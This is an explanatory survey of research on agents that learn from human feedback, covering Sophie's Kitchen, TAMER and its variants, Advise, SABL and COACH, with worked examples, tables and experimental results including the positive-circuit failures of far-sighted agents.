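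Players may also have given up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect. Thomaz and Breazeal point out that a reward in Q-learning affects the agent's choices only when the agent returns to the same state, which can take a long time. Someone who punishes Sophie for picking up the spoon sees it keep holding the spoon.

The researchers tested both explanations with new versions of the game and described the whole series in a journal article, Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), *Teachable robots*. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of that article, positive and negative rewards became more balanced when players could direct a reward at Sophie itself instead of at the general situation. This fits the first explanation, since people who could encourage Sophie separately no longer needed to mix encouragement with their judgments of its actions.

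In another version, if a reward was below −0.25 and the last action was reversible, Sophie immediately undid the action, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. Some actions, such as adding eggs to the batter, could not be undone. The punishment still lowered the action's value as usual. Thomaz tested this version online with 97 players and found significantly fewer failures than with the original algorithm. She argues that a punishment means both that the action was wrong and that the agent should now do something about it, but that ordinary Q-learning uses only the first meaning.

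### Trainers who learn about the learner

Players rewarded Sophie more often over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline, as it had among Cobot's users. Players gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session. In the interviews, many said they had started to reward Sophie more often once they realised it was learning from them.

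The two studies differ too much for this to contradict Cobot's results. Sophie's players, unlike Cobot's, had a clear goal, a single session and a payment that depended on success. But the comparison shows that the amount of feedback depends on the situation as well as on how well the agent behaves. The rise in feedback also suited Q-learning poorly, because Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than late ones.

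Many players also tried object rewards at first and then dropped them, reporting that they did not seem to work. They were right, because the algorithm ignored which object they had clicked on. They inferred this from Sophie's behaviour, without any explanation of Q-learning.

If trainers study the agent, the agent can help them by showing what it is about to do. In a further version of the game, Sophie looked for one second at the object of each action it was considering before it chose one. When several actions had similar values, Sophie looked around for longer, so players could see that it was undecided. Thomaz compared this version with one in which players could guide Sophie but it did not look around. The share of guidance that players gave when Sophie had at least three equally good options rose from 36% to 48%, while the share they gave when it had three or fewer fell from 85% to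 79%. (Situations with exactly three options count in both groups.)

Thomaz concludes that gaze helped people give guidance when Sophie needed it. But Sophie also paused for longer when it had more options, whereas in the other version the pause was always the same length. Players therefore had more time to click in the situations where guidance increased, so longer pauses alone, without gaze, might have produced some of the same effect.

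## TAMER: learning a model of the trainer's approval

The algorithms behind Cobot and Sophie were designed to maximize the total reward a person gave over time. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, took a simpler approach. Their agent learns to predict how its trainer would rate each available action, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", tested this on Tetris. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) adapted the method to tasks that move too fast for a trainer to rate each action separately.

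### The shaping problem

Knox and Stone start from what they call the *shaping problem*. An agent goes through a series of states and picks an action in each. A person who knows what counts as good performance watches the agent and occasionally sends a positive or negative number that reflects their opinion of its recent actions. The agent has to find the policy that performs best using only the states and these numbers.

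A TAMER agent does not use the task's performance measure, even when it would be easy to program, such as one point for every cleared line in Tetris. Sophie's algorithm, by contrast, added the player's rewards to its own penalties. Because a TAMER agent has no reward of its own, the trainer can teach it any behaviour that its model can represent, including deliberately bad play.

TAMER depends on Knox and colleagues' conjecture that people judge an action by what they expect it to lead to. If they do, the agent only has to allow for their short reaction delay. The rest is an ordinary problem of predicting the rating from a state and an action.

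### From key press to action

A TAMER agent repeats three steps. It works out which recent actions the trainer's feedback probably refers to, adjusts a model of the trainer's ratings to fit that feedback, and takes the action that the model rates highest. If H(s, a) is the rating the trainer would give to action a in state s, and Ĥ(s, a) is the model's prediction of it, the agent chooses

a = argmax Ĥ(s, a),

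which means the action with the largest predicted rating in the current state. It looks no further ahead, so its discount factor is 0.

In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could respond to each placement. In the second task, Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, so a trainer who pressed a key was reacting to an action from a few steps earlier. Knox and Stone assumed that each signal referred to one step, but that the agent had no way to determine which. For Mountain Car, they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. They ruled out shorter delays because people cannot respond in less than about 0.2 seconds.

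The weight of a step is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. If the key press comes just as a step ends, the last four steps get these weights:

| Step | Seconds before the key press | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 seconds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 |
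| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 |

The model compares the signal with the weighted average of its predictions for these steps. Suppose it predicted ratings of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, newest first. The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the key press counts as 1, the error is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, and if the steps have nothing in common, the predictions for the three older steps rise by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03. One key press gives little evidence of which of the three steps the trainer liked. Many presses give more, because the action that earns praise keeps appearing in the window while the actions around it vary.

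TAMER takes advantage of what steps usually have in common. Sophie's algorithm kept a separate entry for every state, but a Tetris board of 200 squares has far too many arrangements for that. The Tetris agent in Knox and Stone's first paper therefore represents each board by 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes, and each placement by how it changes them. Its model multiplies each change by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a trainer punishes a placement that leaves a hole, the model also predicts disapproval of placements that leave holes elsewhere on the board.

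The predictions do not have to be accurate as long as they put the actions in the right order. If a trainer would rate two actions 0.9 and 0.2, and the model predicts 0.3 and 0.1, the agent still chooses the right action. This is useful because a short training session may end before the predictions match the trainer's ratings.

The agent also doesn't need to try actions at random to discover better ones. If it prefers a bad action, the trainer keeps punishing that action until its predicted rating falls below that of another, which the agent then tries. This works only if the trainer recognises that a better action exists, because a trainer who is satisfied with a mediocre action will never push the agent to look for an alternative.

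### Why silence is not a zero

TAMER's original algorithm treats a trainer's silence as missing information and leaves the model unchanged, whereas Cobot's algorithm counted every unrewarded action as a 0. Knox and Stone explain that a silent trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped training because the agent already behaves well.

Suppose the model predicts a rating of 0.8 for a good action, and the trainer leaves the room because they are satisfied with it. If the agent counted each silent step as a rating of 0 and corrected a tenth of the error each time, its prediction would fall below 0.1 after 20 repetitions, and it would begin to unlearn an action the trainer approved of.

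In the 2008 Tetris experiment, the amount of feedback trainers gave per game rose until the third game and then dropped sharply, although the games lasted about as long as before. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game and said they did not think they could teach the agent to play any better. After that, most of the agents kept the policy they had.

Ignoring silence can discard information, because some trainers may use it to express mild disapproval. If someone praises good actions and says nothing about the others, the model gets no direct evidence against those other actions.

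### Tetris: quick learning, low scores

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five had a background in artificial intelligence, and four had none in computer science. Nobody told them how the agent learned or how it described the board. Knox and Stone compare the results with published figures for agents that learned by playing alone:

| Method | Lines per game by game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
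|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The last two methods search directly for good policies, without modelling rewards or values. They learn nothing in their first hundred games or more, but eventually clear thousands of times as many lines as TAMER. TAMER would be the better choice when only a few trials are possible, as with a robot that wears out, but a poor choice when a fast simulator is available.

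The figure of three games slightly understates the human effort, because each person had already trained two practice agents and the results come from the third. The comparison also uses figures from different studies, not agents tested side by side. But these details can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 3 games and 120.

The reason TAMER's scores stopped rising is less clear. Knox and Stone suspected that their way of updating the model was partly responsible, since other methods that adjust their weights a little after each move also do badly at Tetris. They also suggested that a weighted sum of board features might be unable to represent a trainer's ratings, even if it can represent an excellent policy. The trainers may also have limited the scores, as most had run out of ideas by the fifth game.

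### Mountain Car: a closer comparison

In Mountain Car, a simulated car starts between two steep hills and must drive back and forth to build up enough speed to reach the top of one of them. The task has a programmed reward of −1 per step, which Knox and Stone used to measure performance but hid from the TAMER agents.

Nineteen people each trained three agents, the first for practice, with 20 attempts per agent. The competing agents used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates from the actions the agent actually takes. Knox and Stone tuned one Sarsa agent to perform best over its first 3 attempts and another to perform best over 20.

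On average, the TAMER agents did better than the 3-attempt version throughout. They also did better than the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts, after which the two were about equal. Results varied considerably between trainers. Agents trained by the five best trainers consistently beat both versions, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better.

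This test was fairer to autonomous learning than the Tetris comparison, and TAMER's lead was smaller. The test may still understate the benefit of a trainer, because Knox and Stone tried many settings for the Sarsa agents and the results leave out the practice this required. A new robot would need that practice too.

### Positive circuits

A TAMER agent considers only the next rating. Earlier projects had also given little weight to later human rewards, though their researchers did not remark on it. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) lists the discount factors they used. Researchers rarely choose a discount factor below 0.9 for programmed rewards, but Cobot's was 0.7 and Sophie's was 0.75. Two projects that taught robots used 0.9. A project that trained a prosthesis controller used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second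 (200 steps) away counted for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its value.

Knox and Stone attribute the pattern to people's preference for praise. Sophie's players had given mostly positive rewards, and so did TAMER's trainers. Of 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines per game gave mostly positive reward.

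The corridor from the introduction shows why this is a problem for an agent that adds up rewards. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step to the right, including the step into the dock, and −0.5 for every step to the left. The feedback is consistent and always favours the correct action. But from square 3, the robot can either enter the dock, which earns 1 point and ends the run, or step left and right forever and earn 0.5 points per round trip. With a discount factor γ, the endless trips are worth

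(−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²).

| Discount factor | Value of entering the dock | Value of going back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited |

A robot with a discount factor of 0.9 or more avoids the dock. At 0.99, the trainer would have to give a reward of about 25 for docking to make the robot dock, and at 1 no finite reward would be enough. Knox and Stone call a loop like this a *positive circuit*. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point because its programmed reward contained one. Here the trainer creates one by giving more praise than criticism.

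A myopic agent does not have this problem because it does not add up rewards over time. It compares 1 with −0.5 and enters the dock. Raising every rating by the same amount would not change its choice, so it can learn from a trainer who is generous with every rating.

### What far-sighted agents did with human reward

The first of the study's six experiments reused the reward models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers. New agents trained on the models' predictions for 4,000 attempts, with discount factors from 0 to 1. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at a discount factor of 1, and all of them went round in circles. As the discount factor rose, the agents generally learned to collect more predicted reward but did worse at the task the trainers wanted them to do.

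But these trainers had taught myopic agents, and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. In the second experiment, people therefore trained far-sighted agents directly. Knox and Stone recruited participants online to teach "Kermitbot", a simulated robot frog, to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. They randomly assigned each person to an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and had usable data from 42 people.

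Kermitbot ran on a new algorithm, VI-TAMER, which learns a reward model as TAMER does and then plans with it. The planning method, *value iteration*, repeatedly recalculates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours:

V(s) = max [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the square that action a leads to and the maximum is over all actions. VI-TAMER went through the whole maze about 40 times during each 0.8-second step. It could therefore find nearly the best policy for the current reward model, so if the robot behaved badly, poor planning was unlikely to be the cause. Unlike the original TAMER, this version also updated its reward model on steps without feedback.

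Fewer agents reached the water as the discount factor rose. The maze was small enough to check every reward model for positive circuits, and 35 of the 42 contained one. Some trainers noticed that praise was not working. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more punishment than reward, and one participant training an agent whose discount factor was 0.9 reported that only the punishment key had worked. Half of the people who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit.

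Trainers could in principle avoid these circuits by giving only punishment, which would teach the agent to finish as soon as possible, but this works only if every possible ending is a success. If the maze also contained a pit that ended the task, an agent that was only punished would learn to go to whichever was nearer, the water or the pit.

### Letting the task continue

Another solution is to remove the ending. In the third experiment, Kermitbot returned to the start when it reached the water, and its algorithm treated this as an ordinary step. In the corridor, the equivalent would be a dock that sends the robot back to square 1. A robot that always goes right then earns 1 point per step, whereas one that goes back and forth still averages 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.9, going right is worth 10 and going back and forth about 2.1.

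With this change, agents with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 did about equally well in an experiment with usable data from 107 people. The 0.99 group had the highest proportion of agents that reached the water five times, but its lead over the other groups with discount factors below 1 was not significant. Knox and Stone describe VI-TAMER as the first algorithm to learn successfully from live human reward while giving substantial weight to the distant future.

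They then tested whether looking further ahead had any practical benefit, using agents that had already learned to reach the water reliably. First they started each agent from ten different squares off the best route. Of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 found the water every time, and agents with lower discount factors succeeded less often. When the researchers blocked the usual route near the end, 9 of the 19 found a way round. Only one of the 14 agents with a discount factor of 0.9 did, and none with a lower one.

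The far-sighted agents had apparently learned something about where the water was, whereas a myopic agent had only learned which way to turn on each square. This difference is the main argument against myopic learning, because a trainer who can only approve or disapprove of individual actions has to micromanage the agent, and the agent cannot find a better solution than the trainer has in mind. The evidence is limited, because agents with different discount factors may have visited different parts of the maze during training.

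VI-TAMER also requires a map of the task and enough time to recalculate every state's value many times per step. This is easy with 30 squares but impossible in most real tasks. In the fourth experiment, Knox and Stone tried a more practical planner that concentrated on squares the agent could soon reach. These agents took an average of 272 steps to first find the water, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER. The likely cause was again the trainers' mostly positive feedback, which raised the values of squares near the agent above the starting value of 0 and so made familiar squares look better than unexplored ones.

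The fifth experiment repeated the Mountain Car test, but the task no longer ended when the car reached the goal. Performance improved at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards but was still poor above 0.9. The sixth experiment added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water was. VI-TAMER again did best when the task continued after each success or failure. When reaching the pit or the water ended the attempt, the weaker planner tended to do better than VI-TAMER, perhaps because it was worse at finding the positive circuits.

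Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for current applications and leave far-sighted learning as a research problem. Their evidence supports this for tasks that end at a goal, since far-sighted learning failed in the same way in two quite different tasks, with both saved and live feedback. But both tasks were simple, and the failure occurs only if the algorithm treats human feedback as reward to add up. The COACH algorithm treats it as an advantage instead.

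### Combining human reward with task reward

A TAMER agent doesn't use a task's programmed reward, even when one exists. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) looked for ways to use it together with human reward. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning.) They call human reward "rich yet flawed" because it evaluates each action but comes from people who make mistakes, get bored and may have low standards. They call the programmed reward "poor yet flawless" because it defines the task but gives little information about individual steps.

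They took the reward models of two Mountain Car trainers, one typical and one the best of the 19. A Sarsa agent then practised alone for 500 attempts, with one of these models to help it. They tested eight ways of using the model:

| Use of the trainer's reward model | Result |
|---|---|
| Add its prediction to the task reward, with less weight after each attempt | Better than Sarsa alone |
| Give its prediction to the agent as an extra feature | Worse than Sarsa alone |
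| Use its predictions as the agent's initial action values | Little or no improvement |
| Add its prediction permanently to the action values | Better overall than Sarsa alone |
| Offer its preferred action as an additional option | Good with the best trainer, bad with the typical one |
| Add its prediction only when choosing an action, with less weight after each attempt | Best overall |
| Let it choose the action, with a probability that falls after each attempt | Second best |
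| Use it as a potential, as in the theorem of Ng and colleagues | Little effect |

The best method, which Knox and Stone later called *action biasing*, affects which action the agent chooses but not how it learns from the results. Suppose Sarsa currently values accelerating left at −100 and accelerating right at −100.5, and the trainer's model predicts ratings of −0.4 and 0.6. Adding these predictions with a weight of 1 gives totals of −100.4 and −99.9, so the car accelerates right. The weight shrinks by 2% after each attempt, so after 100 attempts it is about 0.13. If Sarsa's values have not changed by then, the totals are about −100.05 and −100.42, and the car accelerates left. A mistaken trainer can therefore slow the agent's learning at first but has almost no influence by the end.

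With the typical trainer's model, several of the combined agents did better than both Sarsa alone and the original TAMER agent, over the whole run and in the last 100 attempts. With the best trainer's model, only action biasing and letting the model choose some actions earned more over the whole run than following the model alone. The results come from a single task. For each method that needed a setting, Knox and Stone tried four to six values and reported the best, which makes the combined agents look somewhat better than they would in a new task.

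The potential-based method had the least influence, although it was the one modelled on the theorem about safe bonuses. A potential depends only on the state, so the agent has to infer from ratings of actions how good each state is. Knox and Stone suggest that people's feedback shows which action is better in a given state, but little about whether one state is better than another. They add that trainers may have adapted their feedback to TAMER, which would not have used information about states.

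In these experiments, the person had to finish training before the agent started to practise. In *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2011), Knox and Stone let people give feedback at any time. A weight that shrinks after each attempt no longer works in this setting, because the trainer may come back to correct something. Their method increases the model's influence in situations where the trainer has recently given feedback and slowly reduces it elsewhere. They continued this work in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012). In the same year, Knox concluded in his dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, that two of the combination techniques consistently did better than either kind of reward alone.

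### Deep TAMER and a game of bowling

TAMER's early successes relied on features that researchers chose by hand, such as holes and column heights in Tetris. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues replaced these features with a neural network that learns from screen images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player moves up or down, releases the ball, and can curve it once on its way to the pins.

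Two successive screen images contain 51,200 numbers, far too many for a network to learn to interpret from 15 minutes of human feedback. Before the trainer arrived, the researchers therefore used images from random play to train one part of the network to compress each pair into 100 numbers, from which another network could reconstruct the images. This required no feedback, so the trainer's ratings were needed only to train a small network that used the 100 numbers to predict a rating for each of the four actions.

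Deep TAMER also stores every rating, along with the steps it might refer to, and learns from it repeatedly, whereas the original algorithm learned from each rating once and then discarded it. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps, while the network made an additional update from stored feedback every 10 steps. Deep TAMER also fits the prediction for each step separately to the trainer's rating, whereas the original fitted the weighted total for the whole window.

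Nine people played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine trained an agent that played better than they did. Nine others trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images, and those agents learned nothing useful. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods also failed when given 15 minutes of training, and other published agents had scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270 after days of training.

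Bowling suits this method well. The game rarely awards points, so an agent has trouble learning from the score alone, but anyone can see whether a throw was good. The trainers were not experienced players, so outperforming them is a modest standard. Warnell and colleagues tested only this game because human training data is hard to collect, and the 15 minutes do not include the earlier training on images. The result is still strong evidence that TAMER's weakness on raw images came from its simple model, since both groups of trainers followed the same procedure and only the algorithm differed.

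The trainers did not behave quite as TAMER's original argument assumes, because they tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell, usually 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or the spin that mattered. The researchers therefore used a much longer window, treating every delay from about 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely. At 20 steps per second, each rating applied equally to about 76 steps, and the ball was just rolling during most of them. A distribution favouring short delays, which Knox and Stone had suggested in 2009, gave worse results in a small comparison with eight other trainers.

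Judging a throw by its result brings back some of the credit assignment problem that TAMER was supposed to leave to the trainer. In Bowling, a 4-second window is long enough to cover the delay between the throw and its result. If a cook discovered only at dinner that the robot had added too much salt in the morning, the window would have to be much longer and would contain thousands of irrelevant actions. Knox and Stone had already listed tasks with delayed results as an open problem in 2009.

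## COACH and Advise: feedback as a comment on the agent's policy

TAMER predicts a number for each action. If a trainer presses the reward key three times after one good step and once after another, the agent learns that the first step was better, although the trainer may have meant only "yes" both times. Other researchers treated "good" and "bad" as comments on what the agent is doing rather than as quantities, so the algorithm has to infer what they imply about the right policy.

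### Advise: counting votes

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, introduced an algorithm called Advise. Charles Isbell, who had worked on Cobot, and Andrea Thomaz, who had worked on Sophie's Kitchen, were both on the team. Advise treats each "right" or "wrong" as a vote on whether an action is the best one in its state, and allows for mistaken votes. Let C be the probability that a vote is correct, and Δ the number of "right" votes for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

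C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

Suppose the trainer is correct 80% of the time, and stepping right from square 2 of the corridor has three "right" votes and one "wrong" vote. The surplus is 2, so the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

| Surplus of "right" votes | Trainer correct 80% of the time | Trainer correct 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
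| 2 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.73 |

The less accurate trainer would need a surplus of 14 to make the agent as confident as the more accurate trainer does with 2. If only one action can be right in each state, as Griffith and colleagues assume, a "wrong" for one action also counts in favor of the others. One "wrong" for stepping left would raise the probability that stepping right is correct from 0.94 to 0.985.

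The agent also learns from the task's own reward, using a version of Q-learning that tracks how uncertain each value is and can therefore estimate the probability that each action is best. Advise multiplies this probability by the one from the votes and rescales the results to add up to 1, so nobody has to decide how many points praise is worth. If the probability for the step right is 0.4 from Q-learning and 0.94 from the votes, the combined probability is about 0.91.

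A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting labels still turns them into values. The count is a number, but the agent uses it differently from a reward. More votes only push a probability closer to 1, and the agent does not pass them back to earlier actions, so it has no reason to walk in circles to collect them.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated trainer. They could control how often the trainer commented and how often it was correct. They compared Advise with three older methods, including action biasing, the best of Knox and Stone's eight combinations. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the performance of Q-learning alone and 1 is the maximum possible. With a perfect trainer who commented on every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.58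 and 0.16 for action biasing. When the trainer commented on half the actions and was correct 80% of the time, Advise still scored higher than action biasing in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25).

Advise was also more robust. It never did noticeably worse than Q-learning alone, whereas each of the older methods did in at least one condition. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states, Advise still improved learning, while the older methods had almost no effect because the researchers had tuned them for the smaller game. The method that added feedback to the task reward sometimes sent the agent into loops, as in Pac-Man, where the agent moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near.

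These results favour Advise somewhat, because the researchers gave it the simulated trainer's true accuracy, which would have to be estimated for a human trainer. When they set this value to 55% instead of the true 80%, Advise did little better than Q-learning alone. The formula also assumes that each vote has an independent chance of being wrong. A real trainer who misunderstands a situation will make the same mistake there every time, and the repetition will make the agent more confident in the wrong action.

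### Learning from silence

Cobot's algorithm counted silence as a 0, while TAMER ignored it. Robert Loftin and his co-authors argued that the meaning of silence depends on the trainer's habits. It means "wrong" if the trainer praises correct actions and says nothing about incorrect ones, but "right" if the trainer only punishes.

Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), accounts for these habits. Suppose a trainer praises 70% of correct actions, punishes 10% of incorrect ones and never mistakes one for the other. Silence then follows 30% of correct actions and 90% of incorrect ones. If the agent starts with a 50% probability that an action was correct, silence lowers it to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%.

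A second version, I-SABL, infers the trainer's habits during training. Loftin and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, report that people did use a variety of strategies. In a simple task with human trainers, where choices did not affect later situations, both versions learned faster than algorithms that treated feedback as numbers. The researchers tested tasks that require a sequence of actions only with simulated trainers.

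### Training a dog round the garden

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people think of reward as a message, using a virtual dog that had to reach a house by following a path and staying out of the garden. A trainer who thinks of rewards as incentives should avoid creating positive circuits, which are loops of behavior that earn a net positive reward, while one who thinks of them as messages has no reason to worry about such loops.

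In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single steps, each taken by a different dog. Their responses ranged from a mild electric shock, through doing nothing, to a few treats, which the researchers coded from −1 to 1. The responses along a loop that followed the path towards the house and returned through the garden added up to +1.20 on average. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, so a dog that maximised reward would have kept going round the loop forever.

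The participants seemed to think that dogs take future rewards into account. When the researchers asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises or nothing at all, 92% chose the scoldings and praises. This makes it less likely that the loops arose because people imagined a myopic dog, though participants may have thought a dog would like such a sequence without expecting it to find one.

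In the second experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance: it improved, performed perfectly on days 6 and 7, and walked the loop on day 8. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, although its total reward was positive for only 24 of the 37 trainers. Rewards for correct steps shrank as training went on but remained positive, even when the dog was performing perfectly.

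Ho, Cushman and colleagues compare the same two hypotheses in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, and favour communication. People on the receiving end also seem to treat punishment as communication. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) report that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to be as effective as a harmful one.

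### The same step, rated three ways

Advise and TAMER assume that a trainer's opinion of an action does not depend on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) challenged this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. People's feedback often declines during training, as it did with Cobot, but that could be because trainers get tired. The researchers therefore looked for a change from punishment to praise, which tiredness would not explain.

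They asked people online to train another virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain green squares. The dog could walk straight through the green, take an unnecessarily long detour, or take the shortest safe route. Everyone watched three runs, and the third was always the detour. The first two runs differed between groups, so the detour looked like an improvement to one group, no change to another, and a decline to a third.

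The advantage, which compares an action with the agent's current policy, would change in the same way. Suppose the route through the green is worth 2 points, the detour 5 and the shortest safe route 8. The table compares the advantage of starting the detour with the ratings people gave its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

| First two runs | Advantage of the detour in this example | Mean rating | Median rating |
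|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green (improving) | +3 | 9.8 | 24 |
| Detour (steady) | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest safe route (getting worse) | −3 | −10.8 | −18 |

The agent's earlier behaviour affected the ratings. The group that saw the agent improve differed significantly from each of the others, and most of its members rewarded a step that the other groups usually punished. This is strong evidence against the assumption that feedback depends only on the action, although the paper does not report how many people took part.

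The evidence that people rate the advantage itself is weaker. If they did, the steady group's ratings should have been close to 0, and the group that saw the dog get worse should have given the lowest ratings. Instead, the steady group gave the lowest average rating, though the difference between these two groups was not significant. The trainers in Ho and colleagues' study also kept rewarding a dog that already behaved perfectly, when the advantage of a correct step would have been 0. People may be rating a combination of whether the step was right and whether it was an improvement.

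MacGlashan and colleagues also point out that professional animal trainers learn to give feedback that resembles the advantage. Trainers reward a good action less as the animal adopts it, respond more strongly to larger improvements, and praise an imperfect action at first but punish it once the animal can do better. Skinner's dog trainer used this last method by raising the line on the wall.

### A person in place of the critic

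MacGlashan and colleagues built the algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around this idea. It adjusts the policy directly, using a method called the *policy gradient*, rather than predicting the trainer's ratings.

The policy has adjustable numbers, or parameters, written θ. After the agent takes action a in state s and receives feedback f, COACH changes them by

Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s).

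Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and α is the learning rate. The last term is a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to make the action more likely. Taking the logarithm divides the change in probability by the probability. This compensates for the extra feedback that more probable actions receive because the agent tries them more often.

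Suppose the robot on square 2 has one parameter for left and one for right, and the action with the higher parameter is more likely. Both start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The robot steps right, the trainer sends +1, and α is 0.5. The parameter for right rises by 0.25 and the one for left falls by 0.25, which raises the probability of stepping right to 0.62. Feedback of −1 would have lowered it to 0.38. The parameters don't change when the trainer gives no feedback, so a satisfied trainer can stop without undoing what the robot has learned.

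In an ordinary *actor-critic* algorithm, the policy is the actor, and a second component, the critic, estimates the value of each state. After each step, the critic compares the result with what it expected:

reward + γ × value of the new state − value of the old state.

For the robot that tosses a coin on square 2, a step right gives −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 5.1 = 2.9, which is the advantage calculated in the introduction. If the critic's estimates are accurate, this number equals the advantage on average, even when individual steps have random results. COACH replaces the critic with the person's feedback. Researchers later also applied the advantage to learning from preferences.

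COACH is called "convergent" because its policy is mathematically guaranteed to settle at a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage on average. No small change would improve such a policy, though a very different policy might be better. Feedback equal to the action's value under the current policy also works. Either way, the trainer has to know how the agent currently behaves, including what it would do in situations they have not seen. In Ho and colleagues' second experiment, people's daily judgments of the dog's ability had a correlation of 0.93 with its actual ability, which is encouraging. But the dog's world was tiny, and the steady group's ratings suggest that people who know a policy well may still not rate its advantage.

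### Simulated trainers and a real robot

MacGlashan and colleagues first compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER in a grid where six forbidden squares lay between the start and the goal. They ran each algorithm 99 times with each of three simulated trainers.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for the goal, penalties for forbidden squares | Learned well | Sometimes failed | Poor at first; reasonable once feedback could affect earlier steps |
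| Mainly +1 for every correct step | Failed because of positive circuits | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Advantage of each step | Slow; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved in 100 attempts | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, but only COACH could learn from all three kinds. The comparison may be unfair to TAMER. According to the paper's formula, the simplified version of TAMER added each signal to its stored rating, whereas the original corrects its prediction towards the signal.

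The researchers then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and its trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of −1, +1 or +4. At this speed, feedback had to apply to many earlier actions, so COACH kept a fading record of them called an *eligibility trace*. For feedback of +1 or −1, an action from one second earlier counted about a fifth as much as the latest one. For +4, an action from a minute earlier kept more than 80% of its weight, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence at once.

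COACH learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three, such as following a pink ball, but failed at two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. To teach one of these, driving to a cylinder, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave feedback of +4. With COACH, the robot then drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER had no way to credit that feedback to such a long sequence of actions.

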